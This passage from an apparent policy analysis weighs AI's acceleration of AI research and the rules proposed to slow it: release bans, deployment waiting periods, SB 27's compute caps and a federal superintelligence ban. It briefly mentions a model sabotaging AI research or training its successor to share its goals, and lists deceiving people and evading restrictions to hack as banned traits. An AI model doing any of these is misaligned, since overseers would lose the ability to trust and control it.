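| λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% higher | Twice the original |
| λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | 1.4 | 31% higher | 15 times the original |

The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does so depends on the difference between them. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a tenfold speedup would take about five years from the same starting point and require software roughly ten billion times better than today's. Progress would probably reach a physical limit first. An estimate of r slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence for an explosion that takes only months.

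The estimates could also be wrong in either direction. Developers expanded their computing power rapidly during the years the data cover, so some gains that look like better ideas may have depended on more chips, which would make the estimates of r too high. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's first stage of training, which would make the estimates too low. Ho and Whitfill also had to use the number of authors on published papers as a substitute for research effort.

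Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed earlier estimates of r and called the evidence inconclusive, but recommended preparing for possible acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets a stricter test, in which the returns from making AI cheaper to run and from making it more capable must each exceed 1. Under that test, running ever more copies of a mediocre AI researcher would not be enough.

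Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in models adds to research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. For progress to accelerate by itself, that gain would have to roughly double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

They estimate that each point actually raises productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity with Mythos Preview, and Claude models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. At 15% per point, those 16 points would have made staff about nine times as productive. They think fourfold is probably too high, but also that the effect of each point is growing. Their calculation suggests that the loop could not sustain itself in the first half of 2026, but leaves open whether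 it soon could.

### Whether scarce computing power would stop the loop

The simple model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If a developer had a million AI researchers but enough chips for only a thousand experiments, most of the researchers' ideas would go untested.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the answer depends on how easily extra research labour can make up for a lack of computing power:

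- **Easily.** Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, as in the simple model.
- **To an intermediate degree.** Only labour's share of research effort grows with A, so progress accelerates if (1−γ)λ is larger than β, where γ is computing power's share.
- **Hardly at all.** Fixed hardware puts a ceiling on research effort. Progress accelerates only if ideas become easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers alone could have produced an explosion.

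In the intermediate case, the growth rate can fall even when r is above 1. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has suggested a rough figure of 0.45 for γ. At that value, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, (1−γ)λ is 0.33, which is less than β. Each doubling of A would then lower the growth rate by about 11% instead of raising it by 7%.

Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which case applies by studying how developers balanced staff and computing power as their relative prices changed. In one version of their model, labour could replace computing power fairly easily, but in another, which assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, labour could hardly replace it at all.

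The dispute is therefore largely about whether small experiments are enough. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and AI might help them do this better. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for frontier models, at about 2.5-fold a year, than for small ones, at 1.5-fold. If the best ideas only improve large models, having many new ideas would be of limited use without more chips to train those models.

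Developers could help settle this by giving some research teams more AI labour and others more computing power, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

If experiments are the main bottleneck, regulators could slow progress considerably by limiting computing power for research, and more capable AI agents would do little to offset the limit. If agents can easily make up for missing experiments, regulators would also have to restrict the agents. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so progress could accelerate for a while even if software improvements couldn't sustain the acceleration on their own.

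Two other obstacles could slow the loop. A frontier training run can take three months or more, which delays each new generation even if AI has finished the rest of the work. The supply of internet text may also stop growing fast enough for training after 2028. Data is less of a problem in AI research itself, where an agent can change some code, run it and measure the result.

### Why more code does not mean equally fast research

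Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates how much extra research Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer could represent. If staff used to spend half their time coding, and AI doesn't help with the other half, then under a standard economic model eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times (the square root of eight) as productive.

Research also needs chips, and writing code faster doesn't increase their supply. If labour accounts for 55% of research effort, as Greenblatt suggests, a 2.8-fold gain for researchers speeds up research as a whole about 1.8-fold.

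Even this could be too high, because AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In an early METR trial, developers added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines on comparable tasks when they could use AI. Staff also write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks. Kwa thinks the gain per researcher was probably about 2.5-fold, though he notes some of his METR colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

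When one step of a process speeds up, the slower steps limit the overall pace. Anthropic found that its staff could no longer review code as quickly as Claude produced it. Claude's judgement also lagged behind its technical skill. In one test, Mythos Preview made a piece of training code run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another, a separate Claude compared Mythos Preview's suggestions with researchers' actual decisions. It rated the model's suggestion better in 64% of cases where the researcher had gone off course, but in only about 20% where the researcher had chosen well.

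### Trials and surveys

METR ran the best-known controlled trial of AI's effect on programmers in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, though neither result was clearly different from zero. By then, many developers refused to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most, and METR considers it a poor guide to the true gain. None of these developers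 was doing frontier AI research, so the results are weak evidence about AI's effect on work at Anthropic or OpenAI. A more lasting finding is that people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them.

This is a reason to be cautious about surveys. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) in early 2026 typically said that AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. METR (2026) also criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and question framing.

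Even if researchers knew their own productivity exactly, it would be hard to say how much faster AI was improving. Anthropic has estimated that the gain in productivity would have to be about ten times larger to double its overall progress. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. If staff really were four times as productive, Anthropic was close to doubling its progress by Redwood's estimate but very far from it by its own.

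OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how staff use AI agents instead of relying on self-reported gains. By mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, and staff were running more experiments than ever. But OpenAI also had more chips, and it warned that faster coding doesn't translate directly into faster progress. High-level planning was a tiny share of the agents' work. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

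### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR came closer to measuring the speed of progress when it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half.

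The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced it to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current speedup. That share is much less certain than the speedup itself. The research group Epoch AI found that frontier models also began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. New methods can therefore speed up progress without AI doing much of the research.

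METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check that evidence. The assessment is still much stronger evidence than a company survey, because METR took no payment from Anthropic and could state its main conclusions freely.

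The uncertainty would matter a great deal if a law took effect once AI doubled the speed of research. Anthropic publicly reported in August that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that METR calculated from the private version of that report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A developer that measures its own speedup can easily arrive at a figure just below the legal threshold.

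A doubling alone would not show that progress had become self-sustaining, because Anthropic's chips and staff were also growing and AI could have provided a large but temporary boost. A speedup that kept growing while the developer's other inputs stayed the same would be better evidence.

### What a release ban does to research speed

Because a release ban leaves internal use intact, it affects research only indirectly, and some of these effects make research faster.

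One effect of restricting releases is that chips that would have served customers become available for research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. If future models could match expert researchers at today's running costs, that would be enough to do the work of millions of them. Current models can't, so freed chips help research less today than they would after full automation.

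A developer can quickly find other uses for its chips, as OpenAI did in August. After tests suggested that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI allowed staff to run it only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the research workloads that OpenAI analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total barely changed. This restricted research rather than sales, but a developer would have the same incentive to reuse chips after a release ban.

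The number of chips a ban frees for other uses depends on its scope. If it covers one new model, customers will mostly keep using older ones, so the developer can reassign only the chips it had set aside for the launch. A ban on all of a developer's products would free far more, unless the developer rents its chips and can no longer pay for them.

Lost revenue has the opposite effect, but it takes longer. Sales help pay for the next round of chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect that if progress still depends on more computing power, even minor obstacles to releasing models will slow a developer's growth. Investors currently finance much of this spending, so a developer can survive a short loss of sales, but a long ban, or the expectation of repeated bans, would make investors less willing to fund it.

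In an example with invented numbers, a developer uses 60% of its computing power for research and 40% for customers, and its total computing power triples every year. A ban on all its products lets it move everything to research, but the lost revenue means its total only doubles each year. Its research computing power rises by two thirds at first, but after about 15 months it is lower than it would have been without the ban. After about two years, the total computing it has used for research since the ban began is also lower than it would have been.

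A ban of a few weeks, like the one in June, would end long before lost revenue had much effect. A release ban is most likely to slow research if it lasts for years, covers most of a developer's products and prevents the developer from raising money elsewhere. It would also have to cover the other leading developers, or customers would switch to a competitor.

A developer also learns from its customers, who find a model's mistakes and show how well it handles unfamiliar work. Losing this feedback would do the most harm in fields such as biology, where real-world results are slow and expensive to get. The loss would matter much less in coding and AI research, where agents can test their own work. A release ban could therefore hold back a model's usefulness to the wider economy while its ability to do AI research kept improving.

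A ban on releasing a new model would hurt competitors more than the developer. If the model speeds up AI research, the ban would stop start-ups and rival laboratories from using it in their own research and from training their models on its answers. This could slow the industry as a whole while increasing the leader's advantage. The ban would most affect companies that are far behind, since close rivals have similar models of their own.

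A rule that restricts research directly would avoid most of these problems, but it could still fail if it covered only certain models. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about a California bill that would limit both computing power for research and the early use of new models. The limits would apply only to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and better algorithms may soon let a new model below that threshold outperform the older, larger models that developers could still use.

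## Waiting periods and limits on computing power for AI research

A waiting period, or deployment lag, stops a developer from using a new model in AI research for a set time after training it. An R&D compute cap limits the share of a developer's computing power that may go to AI research. Both rules apply inside the company, even if it never releases the model. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a two-week waiting period for its own models. A week later a California senator introduced SB 27, a bill to make both rules law.

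### Amodei's speed limit and Anthropic's 14-day trial

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's description of his proposed legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Control rods absorb neutrons to keep a nuclear reactor's chain reaction steady. Similarly, AI would keep contributing to research during the waiting period, but at a pace people could follow.

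Anthropic's own trial is much shorter. For 14 days after training each model "that advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, according to the terms quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

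Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts. Its staff can use a new model for safety work immediately, and a model that only matches its predecessor needs no waiting period.

The dates of Mythos Preview illustrate the difference between the trial and the proposed law. Internal use began on 24 February. A 14-day wait starting then would have ended on 10 March, a 60-day wait on 25 April and a 90-day wait on 25 May. The Glasswing partners got the model on 7 April, so under either of the longer waits they would have had it before Anthropic's researchers could use it to improve the next model.

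AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, treats this reversal as an advantage because society would see what a model can do before the model starts speeding up research. A 30-day government review could also take place during the waiting period. But a developer that can't yet use a model for research has more reason to sell it quickly, and a waiting period doesn't help keep a dangerous model from hackers.

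### How much a wait slows research

During a waiting period, researchers keep using the older model. Suppose that model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it three times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the developer does 120 days' worth of unaided research instead of 180. With the new model, it then makes up the missing 60 days' worth in 20 days, so the wait delays it by only 20 days. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the same wait would delay the developer by 48 days.

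The gap between the models depends on how quickly AI is improving. If the factor by which AI speeds up research doubles every D days, and the best model a developer may use is L days old, the wait multiplies that factor by 2<sup>−L/D</sup>. The result can't fall below 1, the speed of research without AI. The table gives the share of the speed-up that remains.

| Speed-up doubles every | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
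|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 92% | 71% | 59% |
| 60 days | 85% | 50% | 35% |
| 30 days | 72% | 25% | 13% |

With a twofold speed-up that doubles every 120 days, a developer under a 60-day wait would still work 1.4 times as fast as without AI. The same wait would reduce a tenfold speed-up that doubles every 30 days to 2.5-fold. A wait therefore has little effect while AI's contribution grows slowly, but a large effect if progress starts to accelerate rapidly. The formula is simplified because it treats the doubling time, D, as fixed. In practice a wait also postpones later models, which lengthens D, so the effect would build up over time.

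Gould and Bostock included this feedback by running the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They say this is because the best AI model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for in September.

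Their result is better evidence of the rough size of the delay than of the exact number of days, because it comes from one group's model and that group expects very fast progress. Still, the worked example above is consistent with this result. Each wait can delay a developer by at most its own length, so a 60-day wait would have to apply to at least six successive AI models to slow the developer by about a year.

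Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants developers to stop altogether, makes a similar calculation about Anthropic's trial. He supposes that self-improvement, once under way, needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, so six 14-day waits would add up to at most 84 days. He compares Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 km/h.

### What SB 27 would require

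Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27) on 7 December. Its sponsors are California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Lifland and colleagues describe the bill's main terms, several of which still have blanks in place of numbers.

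| Part of the bill | What it sets | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in 12 months and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | – |
| R&D compute cap | From 1 April 2027, a maximum share of computing power for training, experiments and AI agents doing research | The percentage |
| Waiting period | From 1 April 2027, a wait after the last change to a frontier model's weights | The number of days |
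| Further state powers | From July 2027, other limits on the rate of progress, and a minimum share of computing power for safety | The limits themselves |
| Reports | Monthly figures on capabilities, computing power and staff's views of how much AI helps them | – |
| Outside verification | From 1 October 2028 | – |
| Fines | Up to $1 million or a share of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, per violation per day | The share of revenue |

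The spending test counts computing power and staff pay. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the state would adjust the caps every quarter.

During the wait, a developer may train the model further, evaluate it, sell it to customers and use it for safety and security. It may not use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models. Because the wait restarts with each change to the weights, a company that adjusts its internal model every day would have to stop changing it and wait before using it for such research.

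Data Governance Signal reports that the bill would let the Governor's Office of Emergency Services delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research, but only after making findings and considering less burdensome options. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the bill as allowing even absolute limits on how capable models may become. He endorses it, but writes that a year earlier he would not have, for fear that it would be implemented clumsily or too aggressively.

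The start date will be hard to meet. The legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 (White 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*), which leaves less than three months to pass the bill and fill in its blanks. California bills ordinarily take effect the following January. An earlier start requires an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or another special route such as the budget (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

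Congress could also override SB 27 by passing the draft Great American AI Act, which would suspend state laws of this kind on AI development. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that nobody has formally introduced the draft.

### Why a cap works sooner than a wait

A cap takes chips away from research as soon as it begins, however much AI contributes. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its computing power for research, and a cap limits this to 30%. If people still do the labour, research effort falls by about 27%, using Greenblatt's rough figure of 45% for computing power's share of research effort. If AI agents do the labour, research effort falls by 50%, because the cap halves the number of both agents and experiments.

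In the standard equation for research with λ = 0.6, the cap would slow algorithmic progress to 83% of its former rate while people do the work and to 66% once AI does it all. With λ = 1.4, the figures are 65% and 38%. The cap would also shrink the developer's largest training runs, an effect these figures don't include. Anthropic's 14-day wait would reduce AI's contribution to 92% of what it would otherwise be, if that contribution doubled every 120 days, and would not slow the work people do.

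However, a cap set as a fixed percentage of a developer's computing power rises as the developer adds chips. Suppose a company's stock of chips grows as fast as the world's, about 3.3-fold a year. If a cap halves the computing power it can use for research, that amount will be back to its original level after seven months. The company would still have half as much computing power for research as it would without the cap, but the amount would grow just as quickly.

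*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by the length of task that AI can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of task length. If that is right, a fixed cap would set progress back once, and progress would then return to its old rate. To keep growth at half its former rate, a developer that starts at 60% would need a cap of about 33% after one year and 18% after two. Quarterly adjustments would make such a schedule possible.

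The paper tested part of its model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both, task length rose with training compute in much the same way. This supports a link between computing power and ability. The paper's model also depends on algorithms improving more slowly when computing power grows more slowly, and the test is weaker evidence for that.

Percentage caps also favor large companies. Under a 25% cap, a developer that wants one more chip for research has to run three more for something else. A company with a huge customer base can do this easily, while a research-focused rival may have no use for the other three chips. Mowshowitz reports that the OpenAI employee known as Roon supports other parts of SB 27 but has mixed feelings about the bill because of such fractional caps.

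### Slowing early or slowing late

The AI Futures Project had compared similar rules in its August proposals. One would require developers to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Another would bar developers from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. In the group's projections, progress was faster under the nine-month wait than under the computing minimums while models were weaker, but slower once they were stronger.

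The group prefers to gain time later in AI development. It thinks the danger of moving too fast is greater then, and more capable models could help with safety and governance during the extra time. A lag also delays when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its goals. People who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid have less reason to oppose a lag, because if they are right, it will do little harm.

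One argument for slowing AI research early is that a rule that works best after AI has taken over research is useless if legislators pass it too late or repeal it before then. An early cap would also give officials practice in measuring computing power and settling disputes while mistakes do less harm. It therefore makes sense for SB 27 to combine both rules, and Lifland and colleagues argue that the two work well together.

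Lifland and colleagues think the bill might gain "quite optimistically, a year or so", and fear that even this would come too late. One of the group's forecasters puts the median date for an AI that surpasses people at AI research at May 2027, a month after the bill's start date, and the others put it later that year. The AI Futures Project has advised the Secure AI Project on the bill, so it is not a neutral judge, but it has published a long list of the bill's weaknesses. Its estimate of the benefit is only as reliable as its guesses about the missing numbers.

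The AI Futures Project points out that officials can't easily use a uniform limit on computing power to punish a company they dislike, whereas judgements about the risk of a particular model leave more room for favouritism. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a serious consideration. SB 27's general cap and waiting period keep some of this advantage, but the further powers of the Office of Emergency Services would depend more on officials' judgement.

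### Small models and the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold

Lifland and colleagues fear that developers will avoid the waiting period by doing their research with new models below 10<sup>25</sup> operations. How soon such models could match the older, larger ones depends on how fast algorithms become more efficient. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model trained three months later needs about 1.6 times less computing power for the same ability. The time-horizon paper gives a lower estimate, 3.5-fold a year. The table shows the largest older model that a new exempt model could match, and includes a case in which progress is twice as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate.

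| Length of wait | Efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year | Sixfold a year | 36-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 9 months | 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 15 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

With a three-month wait and sixfold growth, the exemption would defeat the rule only if the older model had used less than about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If it had used 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, a new exempt model would need almost eleven months of progress to match it. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but not how many fewer. At past rates of progress, a short wait therefore works better than Lifland and colleagues suggest, unless today's best models are close to the threshold. The wait fails much sooner if progress accelerates, which is when it is supposed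 to matter most.

Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. Without any threshold, researchers would have to wait before using even a tiny experimental model, so revising it seems more practical. In August the AI Futures Project mentioned one possibility: barring models from AI research if they score above a set level on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The same threshold affects which companies must comply, because the $1 billion test counts only research spending on models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A company that moved enough of its work to smaller models might avoid the cap as well as the waiting period.

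### Research by other companies

The bill lets customers use a new model during the wait, so a start-up could use it for AI research from launch day. The start-up's work would not count towards the developer's cap either. Lifland and colleagues worry mainly that the developer will obtain the results of such research. It could hire a small firm to design experiments or produce training data with the new model, then buy the results.

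Legislators could close the most direct route by adopting a safeguard from the August proposals, under which developers would agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer usage records. It would be harder to stop a developer from learning through a start-up's published research or by buying the start-up. A rule that attributed all such work to the developer would also punish it for discoveries it had no part in.

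### Measuring the research share

SB 27 measures computing power by counting operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. Chips perform different numbers of operations per second, depending on their design and on how precisely they represent numbers. Suppose a developer divides its chips equally between research and serving customers, but the chips serving customers use a less precise format that allows twice as many operations per second. The developer would report that research used a third of its computing power, although research used half of its chips. Lifland and colleagues note that companies with a wider mix of chips have more room to understate research's share in this way.

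The monthly reports separate research and development from risk mitigation, so developers would also have a reason to relabel their work. Many experiments could go in either category. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful. The AI Futures Project thinks regulators would struggle to tell the two apart, so it proposes requiring developers to publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would then be paying for research that its competitors could also use.

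Similar disputes would arise over the waiting period, for example if an engineer asked a new model to find a bug in software that the company uses both for customers and for training. Lifland and colleagues approve of the bill's definition but think it may need to be more specific before anyone can enforce it. A developer may also be able to start the waiting period early by freezing an unfinished version of a model and continuing to train a copy. It could then use the frozen version for research once that version's own wait had ended. The frozen version would be weaker than the finished model, but probably better than the previous generation.

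### Late checks and uncertain fines

Independent verification would begin 18 months after the cap and the waiting period did. Until then, the regulator could not audit developers and would depend on the companies' own figures and on employees who reported violations. In August the AI Futures Project thought that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh, but it preferred auditors with extensive access inside the company. By the group's forecasts, AI might surpass human researchers more than a year before verification began.

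AB 1, California's other main AI bill of the session, could fill part of this gap. The bill, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would add embedded evaluators to the state's existing frontier AI law, according to Mowshowitz. These evaluators could notice staff using a model during its waiting period, or a research cluster missing from the monthly report. Technical ways to measure chip use could help later, but audits and interviews can begin without them.

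Only the attorney general could enforce SB 27, by seeking fines or a court order. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, which a company might be willing to pay for a decisive lead in AI. The share of revenue used to set fines, which the bill leaves blank, is therefore important. If legislators set it at 0.1%, a year of daily fines for a single violation would cost a company more than a third of its annual revenue. Lifland and colleagues also point out that the bill has no criminal penalties.

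### Costs, competition and safety research

Neither rule requires a developer to switch off its chips. Under a cap, chips that leave research can earn money by serving customers, at least while there is enough demand. The larger drawback comes later, when better models arrive more slowly and people wait longer for any benefits they bring to medicine or science. A waiting period has smaller drawbacks. Investors seemed unworried by Anthropic's trial, which the company announced alongside a delay to its next training run. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company's shares rose by about 8% in early trading.

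Competition with China is a more serious objection. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at roughly four to eight months. The 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock calculated for a 60-day wait is about four months, so it could eliminate the lead if the low estimate is right. The AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies copy American algorithms and train on the answers of American models. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up even if American development stopped completely.

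This reply works better for a cap than for a waiting period that lets developers sell the new model immediately. A foreign company could train on the model's answers or use the model for its own research while the developer's staff were still waiting. The developer could prevent this by delaying the launch until the wait ended, but then the public would no longer see the model before it began speeding up research.

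Rivals within the United States could also gain. Under SB 27, a company that spends $900 million a year on frontier research could use a new model immediately. Mowshowitz expects critics to call the bill regulatory capture. He rightly rejects this charge, because the bill would restrict OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not their smaller competitors.

Both rules could also delay research that makes AI safer. Anthropic's trial and SB 27 each allow a new model to do safety work during the wait, but a cautious company lawyer might forbid any project that could also improve capabilities. Researchers who want to understand the newest model often need to retrain versions of it, which uses the same chips as other experiments. If this retraining counted towards the cap, safety teams would compete with everyone else for less computing power.

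Legislators could avoid this by reserving computing power for safety. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with about 5%, so that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raising the share towards 25% once the publication rules work. SB 27 would let the Office of Emergency Services set a minimum share for safety from July 2027, three months after the cap begins.

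## Moratoria on advanced AI development

A moratorium stops some part of AI research altogether, whereas waiting periods and compute caps only slow it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would halt work on the most advanced models and permanently ban superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped or postponed some of their own training between August and November, but these pauses were short and most research continued.

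### Four kinds of moratorium

| Design | What triggers it | What it stops | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause of fixed length | A law, order or agreement | Usually training above a set size | Automatically, on a set date |
| Pause until conditions are met | A law, order or agreement | Training, research or the building of data centres | When someone decides that the conditions are met |
| Ban on a capability | A model that has the capability or may soon gain it | Building or using any such model | By repeal, unless the ban includes a test for lifting it |
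| Ban on a method | Use of the method, whatever the resulting model can do | For example, letting AI design its own successor | By repeal, unless the ban includes a test for lifting it |

With a fixed-length pause, companies know how long they must wait, but the pause ends on schedule even if nobody has learned to make the next model safer. The best-known example is the six-month pause proposed in an open letter in March 2023. More than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a statement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter was published.

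A pause that lasts until conditions are met avoids an arbitrary end date, but whoever judges the conditions can end it early or prolong it indefinitely. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders proposed in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Developers could keep training models in existing data centres. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, propose a much broader pause. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risk. People could keep using today's safe applications.

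In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Unlike the letter, the statement did not call for limits on ordinary AI development, which probably made it easier to sign.

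A developer can't be sure what a model can do until it has trained the model, and by then it may be too late for a capability ban to prevent the harm. Legislators can deal with this by also banning weaker abilities that tend to come first, as Sanders and Casar tried to do, or by banning the method that would produce the dangerous model.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes its two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers a system that outperforms people in most intellectual domains or tasks, and the second covers a system that could devise and act on a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

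An earlier summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that current models already meet that description. The bill's first definition sets a higher bar by requiring a system to outperform people in most domains, but the bill would still need a way to count domains and choose which people to compare the model with.

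Alongside its permanent capability ban, the bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a license, called a charter, from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

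Full staffing is a strange condition for ending a pause because it has little to do with whether AI is safe. A Congress that wanted to prolong the pause could underfund the department, and a president who opposed regulation might quickly staff it with officials who would write weak rules. A better condition would concern the rules themselves, such as requiring the department to have tested its review process on existing models.

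Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders' office compares to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company.

### Traits that today's models already have

The most far-reaching part of the bill concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six listed traits. They include the ability to:

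- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
- get round restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people
- modify its own functions

This ban explicitly covers deployment inside a company, so unlike most rules on release, it would apply to the use of AI in AI research. Reason, a libertarian magazine, points out that the sponsors said when they announced the bill that today's models could already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". By the sponsors' own account, the bill would also make the leading developers' current products illegal. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

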